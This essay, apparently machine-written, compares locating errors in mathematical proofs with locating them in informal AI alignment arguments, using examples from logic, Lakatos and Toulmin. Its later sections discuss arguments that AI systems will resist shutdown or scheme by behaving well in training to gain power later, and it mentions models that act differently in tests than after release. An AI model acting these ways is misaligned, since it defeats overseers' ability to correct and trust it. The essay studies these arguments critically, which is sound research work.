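# Locating errors in informal alignment arguments and in mathematical proofs

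## What it means to locate an error in an argument

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that "alignment" has several incompatible definitions and uses the word in the plain sense that an AI behaves as intended.

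Much of the reasoning in AI alignment is written in ordinary prose, without symbols or theorems. An informal alignment argument starts from claims about how developers train AI systems, or about what capable agents tend to do, and ends with a claim about how some system will behave, often one that nobody has built yet. For example, one might argue that because developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false answers, training will teach the model to give false answers where people would approve of them.

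A reader can usually identify the line where a wrong mathematical proof fails, but a wrong alignment argument often has no such line. The fault may lie in a definition, in the choice of question, or in something the author never wrote down, so a careful reader can check every sentence and find nothing to object to.

### Premises, steps and readings

An argument has premises, which are the claims it starts from, and a conclusion. A step is one move from the premises or earlier lines to a new line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. For example, the argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel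 devices is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true. During John Paul II's lifetime, this was the case for the argument that every pope lives at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. An argument of the same form would conclude that the Earth is a basketball because all basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

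A bad argument can have a true conclusion. A schoolchild who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by an unjustified step. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for an independently known right answer against which they can score a judgement. Someone who has the ground truth about the fraction can check that 1/4 is correct, but has to examine the step itself to decide whether crossing out the sixes is valid.

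Validity also depends on how an argument's sentences are read. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that they are calling on dignitaries or that they are themselves dignitaries from elsewhere. If we add the premise that visiting dignitaries is always boring, the conclusion that the King and Queen are doing something boring follows only on the first reading. Logicians deal with this by writing in artificial languages in which a sentence's grammar matches its logical form, but alignment researchers mostly write in English.

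In a step check, a reader goes through an argument line by line and asks whether each line is acceptable and whether it follows from what came before. Any fault found this way is a step error, which means the reader can trace it to one stated line that is false or does not follow.

### A proof that 1 = 2

The standard classroom example of a step error takes two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero.

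1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (replace a by b, since they are equal)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

The error is in line 5, which divides both sides of line 4 by a − b. Since a equals b, a − b is zero, and division by zero is undefined. For example, if a and b are both 1, line 4 becomes 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, which is true, but line 5 becomes 2 = 1, which is false. Lines 6 and 7 contain no further error because they follow from line 5, and the division in line 7 is valid since b is not zero.

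Nobody needs to ask the author what he meant by "divide". It is true that he relied on something he did not write down, namely that a − b is not zero, and in that sense there is an unstated assumption here too. But the rule for dividing both sides of an equation comes with that condition attached, so a reader who checks line 5 against the rule runs straight into it. (Proofs in general have this feature, since the conditions for each permitted move are fixed in advance.)

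### Three lines about shutdown

Now take an argument in words, much shorter than anything a serious author would publish:

1. Capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. Whatever pursues goals resists shutdown.
3. So capable AI systems will resist shutdown.

This has the same form as the argument about toasters, and it is valid as long as "pursue goals" means the same thing in both premises.

On a weak reading, a system pursues a goal if its behaviour reliably tends towards some result. In this sense, a chess program pursues checkmate and a thermostat pursues twenty degrees. Line 1 is then easy to accept, because a capable system is more or less by definition one that gets results. But line 2 is false. The chess program plays to win, but it does nothing about its power switch, because the switch is not part of the game.

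On a strong reading, a system pursues a goal if it has some lasting picture of how the world should be, compares plans by how likely they are to bring that about, and takes into account what may happen to itself on the way. Line 2 now looks much better, since a system that is off cannot carry out its plan, although there are still exceptions, e.g., a system whose goal includes deferring to the person at the switch. The problem is now line 1, which makes the substantial empirical claim that capable systems have goals of this kind. The argument offers no evidence for this claim, and as Casper and colleagues point out, it is unclear what coherent "goals" present-day systems have.

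One reviewer marks line 2 as false and another marks line 1 as unsupported. Each is right under their own reading of "pursue goals", and a reader can't tell from the three lines alone which reading is correct. If the author meant the weak sense in line 1 and the strong sense in line 2, the error is equivocation, which is using one word or phrase in two senses so that each line is plausible only in a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the familiar example that life ends in death and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. Readers soon notice that mistake because a dictionary is enough to separate the two senses of "end". The senses of "pursue goals" are harder to separate because many systems fall between a thermostat and a long-range planner, so an author can sincerely defend each premise in turn without noticing the shift.

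The author could reasonably reply that both premises may hold in a middle sense, such as one describing a system that plans over many steps to finish a task and treats interruption as one more obstacle. That may well be right, but it depends on whether capable systems are like this, which a reader cannot find out by rereading the three lines. Someone has to notice that line 1 needs to be rewritten to spell out the middle sense. Once it is, the disagreement becomes an ordinary one about a stated premise, which a step check could find.

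Exposing the equivocation also would not show that capable systems will accept shutdown. They might resist it for another reason, such as training that rewarded them for finishing tasks whatever happened.

### Where a fault can sit

Textbooks tend to sort bad arguments by pattern. Irving Copi's 1961 *Introduction to Logic*, for example, explained eighteen informal fallacies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A cruder sorting, by where one would have to look to find the error, is more useful to someone reviewing an argument.

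- Inference: a line does not follow from the lines before it, as with the popes and the basketballs.
- Stated premise: a claim in plain view is false, like the one about golden toasters.
- Definition: a key term has no fixed meaning, or has a meaning that decides the disputed question beforehand, as when an opponent of capital punishment calls it "murder" and infers that it is wrong.
- Framing: the author's choice of question, categories and comparison cases keeps the right answer out of view, e.g., by asking which of two training methods is safer when neither is safe enough to use.
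- Unstated assumption: the conclusion needs a claim that the text never makes, such as that a model which behaves well in tests will behave the same way after release.
- Analogy: the things compared differ in the respect that matters, as in the inference that a nation will want to use new weapons because a child wants to play with a new toy.
- Omission: the author leaves out a consideration that would change the conclusion, for instance a known attack that defeats the safety method under discussion.

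A false premise and a bad inference are both step errors. The remaining entries are flaws outside the steps, so an argument can have them even when every line is acceptable as read. If the flaw is in framing or omission, a critic may want to add sentences without changing any of the existing ones.

The same small gap in an argument can be classified as an unstated assumption, a matter of definition, or a faulty inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "Juan is a bachelor; therefore he is not married" to show that logicians disagree about form. Some insist that the argument has an implicit premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Others unpack the definition of "bachelor" and find the argument valid as it stands. Its surface form, "x is F, therefore x is not G", is not valid in general.

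In a deductive argument, every unstated assumption can correctly be classified as a step error in the final line, because the conclusion does not follow without the missing premise. But this classification is not much use to a reviewer. Ordinary prose often leaves premises out, most of the gaps are harmless, and from an objection to the word "so" the author learns only that something is missing. The reviewer still has to work out what the missing premise is and whether it is true, and the stated lines may not help much with either.

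### Research that only argument can evaluate

How much of alignment research has this problem depends on how people can check it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research into three categories on that basis. In the first, the main question is whether a number improved, such as a model's score at predicting text. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. He includes mathematics and logic here because the methods for checking them are strong and well established. The third is conceptual research, which available experiments and formal methods do little to evaluate. He describes its procedure as "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view, and … that's it", and his central examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political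 debate.

The definition depends on how the work is evaluated, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could evaluate it through its empirical predictions and its mathematics. The same is true of more modest science. Suspecting that two laboratories have measured different quantities under one name takes conceptual thinking, but a further measurement can test the suspicion.

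Timing also affects whether a claim can be checked. A forecast about 2040 has a ground truth that everyone will know in 2041, but someone who must act on the forecast now can't use it. Carlsmith observes that as AI systems have become more capable, researchers have been able to test ideas that used to be purely theoretical, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later.

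*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a related definition, under which a question is conceptual, roughly, if nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer or a widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its paradigm example of a question that is not conceptual is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is true, even though no one knows the answer. The paper also shows that both kinds of question can arise within one subject. In the study of voting systems, whether a given set of axioms is mutually inconsistent is a mathematical question, but whether a formal definition faithfully represents the intuitive idea of fairness behind it is a conceptual question that a proof from the axioms does not settle.

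Plenty of alignment research is experimental. Carlsmith's examples include a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues found that language models became notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code, and 2023 work in which Burns and colleagues tested whether weak supervision can bring out the abilities of stronger models. Other research is at least partly formal. Researchers can check these experiments and theorems for mistakes in the same ways as those in any other field. The difficulty of locating errors outside the steps concerns the informal part of alignment research, which covers the case for worrying about misalignment in the first place, descriptions of how things might go wrong, proposals that nobody can test yet, and overall safety strategies. Carlsmith also classes several attempts to formalise notions such as agency as conceptual, even though they contain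 mathematics. The voting example suggests why, since a reader can check the theorems without learning whether the definition captures agency.

Experimental alignment work also relies on informal arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear evaluation criteria, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while drawing out the implications of a research paper is fuzzy. The paper argues that alignment has many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot directly observe whether a system will misbehave once it is in use. They instead measure stand-ins, such as the system's honesty in tests or the behaviour of a weaker and safer model,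 and then judge what the result implies for the real case. Even when the measurement is sound, that judgement is an informal argument and can contain any of the faults listed above.

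## Why checking every step settles a proof but not an informal argument

A formal proof relies on explicit lists of defined terms, premises, and inference rules. It is a finite series of lines, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The proof is correct exactly when every line meets this condition, so a reader who has checked every line has checked the whole proof.

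Logicians choose rules that never lead from true lines to a false one, so a correct proof from true premises has a true conclusion. If the premises are true, the first line is true, because it must be a premise. Each later line is either another premise or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, so it is true as well, and this includes the last line, which is the conclusion.

We can also use this reasoning to find errors. If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, one line must be the first false one. It is not a premise, and every line above it is true, so no permitted rule could have produced it. In the proof that 1 = 2, line 5 is the first line that is false when a and b are both 1, so a reader could tell that the step to line 5 is invalid without knowing that the error is division by zero.

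All of this requires each term to keep one meaning, each permitted move to be on the list, and each premise to be on the page. An alignment argument in ordinary prose usually meets none of these conditions. For instance, the first false line in the three-line argument about shutdown is line 1 or line 2, depending on what "pursue goals" means. (Even a formal proof settles only the statement at its end, so if someone translated the original question into symbols wrongly, a perfect proof answers a different question.)

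### Spot checks

Suppose a proof has 100 lines and exactly one is bad. A reader who checks 10 lines at random, and recognises a bad line on seeing it, has a 10% chance of finding the error. A reader who checks 50 lines has a 50% chance, and one who checks all 100 is certain to find it. If five lines are bad, a reader who checks 10 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one.

Readers also overlook errors. If a reader recognises a bad line only 80% of the time, the chance of finding a single error in a 100-line proof falls to 8% when they check 10 lines and 80% when they check them all. A second reader who also checks every line, and whose mistakes are independent, raises that 80% to 96%, because both miss the error only 4% of the time. Checking more lines or adding readers therefore makes a step error more likely to be found.

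If all 100 lines are acceptable as read and the flaw is in something the author left out, a step check has no chance of finding it, regardless of the number of lines or readers. This follows from the definition of a flaw outside the steps, so it holds however skilled the readers are. Someone reading line by line may well think of a consideration the author never mentioned, but that goes beyond a step check, and the figures above don't measure how often it happens.

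### One good form is enough, but one bad form is not

A reader who thinks a line does not follow still has to show it, which is harder than showing that a line does follow. The philosopher James Oliver made the main point in 1967, and Gerald Massey developed it in the 1970s into a claim about an asymmetry between the two tasks. In *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, Finocchiaro sets out their case and replies to it.

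An argument's form is the pattern that remains when letters replace some of its content. A form is valid if no argument with that form has true premises and a false conclusion, and an argument is formally valid if it has at least one valid form. Every argument has several forms, because we can replace more or less of its content. For example, every argument with two premises, good or bad, has the form "P; Q; so R". This form is invalid, so having an invalid form is not enough to make an argument bad.

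Oliver's example is more interesting because a reviewer might really be fooled by it:

1. If something is red, everything is red.
2. Everything is red.
3. Therefore, something is red.

If we use letters for whole sentences, this argument has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", which textbooks list as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. But the argument is valid, because line 3 follows from line 2 alone (provided that at least one thing exists). The letters don't show this because they represent "something is red" and "everything is red" as unrelated sentences.

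So to show that an argument is formally invalid, a critic has to show that none of its forms is valid, and Massey pointed out that nobody has a complete list of valid forms. Logicians keep adding new ones. For example, the argument "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" is obviously fine, but according to Massey its formal validity was in question until the philosopher Donald Davidson devised a suitable form for it in 1968. A critic who had rejected it a year earlier because it fitted no known valid form would have been wrong.

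Massey concluded that the only legitimate way to show that an argument is invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If that is right, reviewers have very little to work with. The method does not work on the argument that John Paul II was a pope because he lived at the Vatican, since the conclusion was true. It also does not work on a forecast about AI systems that nobody has built, since nobody yet knows whether the conclusion is true.

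Erik Krabbe, in a chapter of *Logic and Argumentation* (van Benthem, van Eemeren and colleagues, 1996), argues that critics may also use their imagination. He takes an example from Massey in which both premises and the conclusion are true: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not; so Harrisburg is. If Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. This shows that the argument is invalid without our having to settle what its form is. Krabbe's account seems to me to describe what good critics do. It also suits alignment arguments, because a critic can describe a possible system for which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

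Finocchiaro goes further and says the asymmetry "evaporates". He argues that showing validity is less rigorous than it looks, because someone has to translate the English into a form first. We read "Sam and Sue are doctors" as saying that each of them is a doctor, but we can't read "Tom and Dick weigh 200 kilograms" the same way. Only our knowledge of English tells us which translation is right. He also thinks showing invalidity is less hopeless than Massey claims. He adopts Thomas McKay's suggestion that an invalid form does count against an argument if it captures every detail likely to matter to the argument's validity. The form "if P then Q; Q; so P" fails this test for Oliver's example because it leaves out "something" and "everything". Whether a form captures all the relevant details is a matter of degree, and someone may later revise the verdict.

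Massey's claim was also part of a wider attack on the idea that fallacies exist. Trudy Govier, who replied to it, says in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* that philosophers now generally accept that the attack failed. But none of these replies affects Oliver's point about forms. A reviewer who writes "this is affirming the consequent" in the margin has given a reason for suspicion, but still has to show that the author was not relying on something the pattern leaves out.

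### Toulmin's warrants

Authors often rely on something they did not write down. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this missing part the warrant. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data and his nationality is the claim. The warrant is a general licence to draw conclusions of this kind, in this case that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone questions the warrant, the author can offer backing for it, such as the nationality laws of the time. Toulmin includes "presumably" because the warrant has exceptions, such as a person whose parents were both foreigners.

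The usual alternative is to treat a warrant as a missing premise. We write it in as another line, and the argument can then be valid in the ordinary sense. For a reviewer the difference between the two approaches matters less than a difficulty they share, which is deciding what the missing part says. Suppose a developer writes:

1. The model answered honestly in all of our tests.
2. So it will answer honestly after release.

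A reviewer could fill the gap with "any model that is honest in tests is honest after release". This makes the argument valid, but the premise is far too strong, since a model might be able to tell a test from real use. The reviewer could instead write "if this model was honest in these tests, it will be honest after release". This also makes the argument valid, but it only restates the move from line 1 to line 2, leaving nothing new to examine. A more useful premise is that the tests resembled real use in every respect that affects this model's honesty. The reviewer can investigate that, for example by checking whether the test questions looked artificial. But the developer did not write this premise, and a different reviewer might have chosen another.

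Toulmin's scheme therefore helps a reviewer see that there is a gap and what kind of statement belongs in it, but doesn't supply the statement. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst are harsher in their survey in *Logic and Argumentation*. They say Toulmin failed to provide the alternative to formal logic that he wanted, partly because he identified logic with the traditional syllogism and partly because he neglected the setting in which people argue. The setting can affect whether a missing premise matters. If the developer and the reviewer both know that the tests used recorded conversations with real customers, the gap in the argument above may be harmless, though nothing on the page shows this.

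### Counting the corners of a picture frame

Lakatos (1963) argued in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* that only formalised mathematics is free of such gaps, though the discussion so far has treated mathematics as a whole this way. He accepted that a machine can check whether a formal proof is valid. But most mathematicians write informal proofs, and he wrote that finding a mistake in one takes as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and sometimes takes decades or even centuries.

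His text is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class is discussing polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Let V be the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra. Leonhard Euler published it in the 1750s, and the teacher presents a proof of it that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

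1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so we need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the sum stays the same again. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

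Reducing the cube's ten triangles to one takes nine removals, four of which take away one edge and five of which take away two edges and a corner. Every removal works, and Lakatos notes that the doubts his pupils go on to raise did not occur to Cauchy or to many other excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians.

One pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the network. No edge or corner goes with it, so the sum drops from 1 to 0, and line 3 is false. But the cube still satisfies the conjecture. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, meaning one that refutes a lemma (an intermediate claim in the proof) without necessarily refuting the conjecture. The teacher repairs line 3 by allowing only the removal of triangles at the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removing boundary triangles in which the eighth removal takes away two edges and no corner. This leaves two separate triangles,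 for which the sum is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists. The proof needed this claim all along, and according to Lakatos's footnote, a proof of it for the relevant solids first appeared in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. Another pupil offers a picture frame whose four sides meet in diagonal joints at the corners. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the sum is 0. The frame is also a local counterexample, because a surface with a tunnel through it does not stretch flat when we cut out one face. In this case a reader can trace the failure to line 1. Simon Lhuilier, who published the frame in 1812–13, also noticed that a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4. (He got the idea from a mineral collection in which some crystals contained other crystals.)

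| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with diagonal joints | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Picture frame without the joints | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Some people continued to defend the conjecture. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil called Delta replies to each counterexample that the object is not really a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. Another pupil sarcastically suggests that Delta should define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos cites an author who proposed roughly this definition in 1860. As late as 1890, another mathematician wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all indecision.

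The two picture frames in the table show how much depends on definitions. If we leave out the eight diagonal joints, the front of the frame is a single ring-shaped face, and so is the back. The sum is then 2. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) mentions this in passing. So whether the frame is a counterexample depends on whether a ring counts as a face, and the teacher's version of Cauchy's proof does not specify this. Even if a ring counts, the proof still fails for this frame because of the tunnel, so the frame satisfies the formula for some other reason.

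The cylinder is the closest thing here to a flaw outside the steps. It has no corners, two circular edges and three faces (a top, a bottom and a curved side), which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It also seems to satisfy everything that the proof states. If we remove the bottom, the rest stretches flat. The lemma behind line 2 says that any diagonal cuts a face into two pieces, which holds trivially for the cylinder because faces without corners have no diagonals. A pupil objects that removing the curved side instead would leave two separate discs, whereas the network should be in one piece. The pupil who proposed the cylinder asks, "But who has ever stated this lemma?" Everyone had taken it to be stated implicitly. Lakatos calls such an assumption a hidden lemma. Currie explains that if an object refutes the conjecture without refuting any stated premise, the premises did not establish the conclusion,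 and someone has to find the hidden lemma and add it.

Mathematicians also have unstated assumptions and unsettled definitions. Bağçe and Başkent point out that the dialogue is a rational reconstruction that departs from the actual history in places. We also cannot tell from one theorem how common such flaws are. But the footnotes show that good mathematicians could read this proof for decades without seeing what it assumed.

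Mathematicians can check a disputed proof against a specific object, an option alignment researchers mostly lack. Anyone who doubts that the picture frame is a counterexample can count its corners, edges and faces, and will get the same answer as everyone else once they agree on what a face is. Mathematicians can then use the counterexample to find where the proof needs work. They later replaced the conjecture with a more general formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of tunnels. This gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame with joints, and its definitions specify which objects it covers. Researchers arguing about how a future AI system will behave may have no such object to check.

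### Is every gap an invalid step?

A logician might say that we only distinguish step errors from flaws outside the steps because we check carelessly, since a strict enough checker would object to the final line of any argument with an unstated assumption. The reasoning about the first false line supports this view. Once we have fixed what every sentence means, the first false line in an argument with a false conclusion must be either a premise or a line that does not follow from the ones before it. This is true of arguments in English as well as in symbols.

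I think this is correct but does not help much, because a strict check also fails nearly every good informal argument. Failing the check is therefore almost no evidence that an informal argument is bad. For example, one could argue that it will rain in Bergen next November because it has rained there in every November on record. The conclusion does not strictly follow, since a drought is possible, but nobody planning a trip should ignore it.

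Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 100 arguments are good and 50 are bad, and that a strict check rejects all of the bad ones and 49 of the good ones. A rejection then raises the probability that an argument is bad from 50% to only about 50.5% (50 out of 99). A more discerning reviewer might reject 40 of the bad arguments and 10 of the good ones. This reviewer misses 10 bad arguments, but an argument they reject has an 80% chance of being bad.

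Krabbe, in the same volume, builds this into his account of what a critic has to prove. The critic must show both that an argument is invalid and that the invalidity is "vicious", meaning that it breaks rules the participants accept. For instance, the rules might count an invalid move as a fallacy only if standard checks would have revealed it, so that the author is to blame for not making them. Other theorists have given up strict validity as the standard. Anthony Blair and Ralph Johnson ask whether the premises are relevant, acceptable and sufficient for the conclusion. Pinto (2000), in *Logical form and the link between premisses and conclusion*, takes up Govier's broad notion of "umbrella validity", which counts an argument as valid if its premises are properly connected to its conclusion and give adequate reasons for it. These standards can separate the forecast about Bergen from a bad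 forecast, but to judge whether reasons are adequate, a reader has to consider much more than the text of the argument.

The logician has a better reply: a strict checker should send the argument back until the author has filled every gap, rather than just fail it. Authors who do this often discover what they were assuming, and a flaw outside the steps then becomes a stated premise that anyone can challenge. But an author can fill any gap with a sentence that asserts the missing step without supporting it, as the developer could with "if this model was honest in these tests, it will be honest after release". In Lakatos's classroom, the teacher says that we should remove the triangles in such a way that V − E + F does not change, and a pupil mocks this by agreeing that if we do that, then V − E + F does not change.

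It is also unclear when to stop making assumptions explicit. When the class decides to turn the proof's lemmas into conditions of the theorem, one pupil asks whether to include the condition that all triangles have three corners. Another suggests stopping at trivially true lemmas, but the early versions of line 3 also looked trivially true until someone found the right triangle to remove. A formal proof stops at the axioms. Alignment researchers have no agreed list of axioms, so they must judge where to stop, and two careful people may stop at different places.

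The objection also doesn't apply to every flaw outside the steps. Suppose someone shows that training method A is safer than training method B, and every line is true and every inference is valid. A strict checker would be right to pass this argument, even though framing the question as a comparison may mislead a developer into using A when neither method is safe enough to use.

### What the author left out

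If a conclusion follows strictly from some premises, it still follows when we add any other premises. A reader who has checked a proof can therefore ignore everything its author did not mention. This is rarely true of informal arguments. For example, Harry's birth in Bermuda is a good reason to think he is a British subject, but it stops being a good reason when we learn that both of his parents were foreigners, even though he was still born there.

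A reviewer of an informal argument therefore has to ask what else is true. In a footnote, Finocchiaro mentions a similar point that the philosopher Michael Scriven made about products. Unsafe brakes are enough to reject a car, but accepting it requires many good qualities. Finocchiaro observes that this reverses Massey's asymmetry, since here the unfavourable verdict is the easy one. Both asymmetries arise because one example is enough to show that something exists. A single valid form shows that an argument is valid, and a single fatal omission shows that it is bad. Showing that there is no valid form, or no such omission, would require searching an endless list.

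John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a biological example of this when he and Carlsmith discussed whether AI systems could do alignment research. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release as signals. Some sources said about 1 millisecond and others said about 10. As far as he could tell, the smaller number came from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells, and assuming that it disappears mainly because cells reabsorb it. He believes that most of it instead drifts out of the gap. If so, the measurement was accurate for how quickly the chemical leaves the gap, but not for how quickly cells reabsorb it.

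Wentworth imagines a researcher, Emma, who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, most of which give about 10 milliseconds, and concludes that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. She never suspects that one of the measurements has the wrong label, because that idea is not an experimental result. The original papers would not state the assumption behind that label, and their authors might not even have noticed making it. Wentworth concludes that ordinary science depends heavily on the kind of conceptual thinking that Emma leaves out.

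Carlsmith agreed that it does, but denied that this makes the question conceptual in his sense, which concerns how people can evaluate a claim, not how they come up with it. If an AI system told us that the chemical leaves the gap faster than cells reabsorb it, we could plausibly test that by experiment. We would still have to interpret the results, but we could go back and forth between interpreting them and taking more measurements.

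Wentworth answered that if he asks an AI reviewer whether a paper is missing any key ideas and it names one, he can usually verify that the idea is missing. But if it replies that the paper looks good, he can't verify that nothing is missing. He added that the second case already happens with language models, which sometimes praise a model he has proposed without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

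I think each is right about a different claim. Carlsmith's experiment tests the statement that most of the chemical drifts away, and someone has to make that statement before anyone can design the experiment. A report that nothing is missing contains no such statement to test. Carlsmith also replied that the difficulty is not special to alignment. Companies will also want AI systems that do not overlook things in biology or in the design of better AI, so they have reason to work on the problem, and he expects the solutions to carry over to alignment as long as the systems are not deliberately withholding what they know. That may be true for the parts of alignment research that resemble biology, but he is less optimistic about the parts that resemble philosophy, where people have found it harder to evaluate each other's work.

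Another participant in the discussion proposed a lower bar, that an AI reviewer should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. This requires a comparison between two reviewers rather than a claim about everything that could be missing. One could test it on arguments with known omissions, although a reviewer who does well on those might still miss one that nobody has thought of yet.

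## Four alignment arguments whose disputed points are not in the steps

Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about informal arguments for how advanced AI systems will behave. In the four disputes below, critics accept most of the defenders' written steps. They object to what the defenders count, what they leave unstated, how they pose the question, or what they compare AI with. Defenders have answered all of these objections, sometimes well, so it remains open in each case whether the alleged fault is real.

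### Counting the schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He sets out a well-known argument for expecting schemers. The argument concerns neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in many small steps that tend to raise its score. Suppose developers reward a network for collecting gold coins.

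1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting gold coins or getting reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now will help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

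Line 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy for a system with such goals, and Carlsmith states this condition.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the move from line 3 to line 4. They apply the same reasoning to whether SGD produces networks that overfit, a question whose answer we know. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can give any answers to the new examples. By the same reasoning, then, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits, other things equal.

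They work out the numbers for an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and the training set contained 992 of them. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. The share of these that also get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen. An inability to overfit does not explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) scored 98.5% on the new data.

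Belrose and Pope think that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. This principle does not appear in lines 1 to 4. Its results also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we treated every resting angle of a falling die as equally likely, we would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods.

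But Carlsmith had already criticised lines 1 to 4, which he calls the "strict" counting argument. In his example, Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, so he may well have eaten Mexican. Carlsmith also supposes there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel this advantage, and a very large training run may have over a million steps.

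A "hazy" version of the argument persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training will not select one. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have said the same about overfitting. Carlsmith agrees, but replies that it might have been reasonable to say so before anyone had the evidence. That evidence may also tell us little about scheming. If we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we know that he likes golf but very little about where he will have dinner. To use the overfitting result against scheming, a critic would have to say what kind of network SGD prefers and show that schemers are not of that kind.

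Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work Carlsmith cites for the counting argument, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they were wrong to count functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs. SGD selects parameter settings, and many settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a network has 20 on/off switches. A general rule for addition takes five switches, and the other 15 make no difference, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings produce the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 12 switches, and the other eight determine the network's answers to new problems, so 2^8 = 256 settings memorise the examples, each producing a different function. The memorising functions therefore outnumber the rule by 256 to 1, but the settings that produce the rule outnumber the settings that memorise by 128 to 1.

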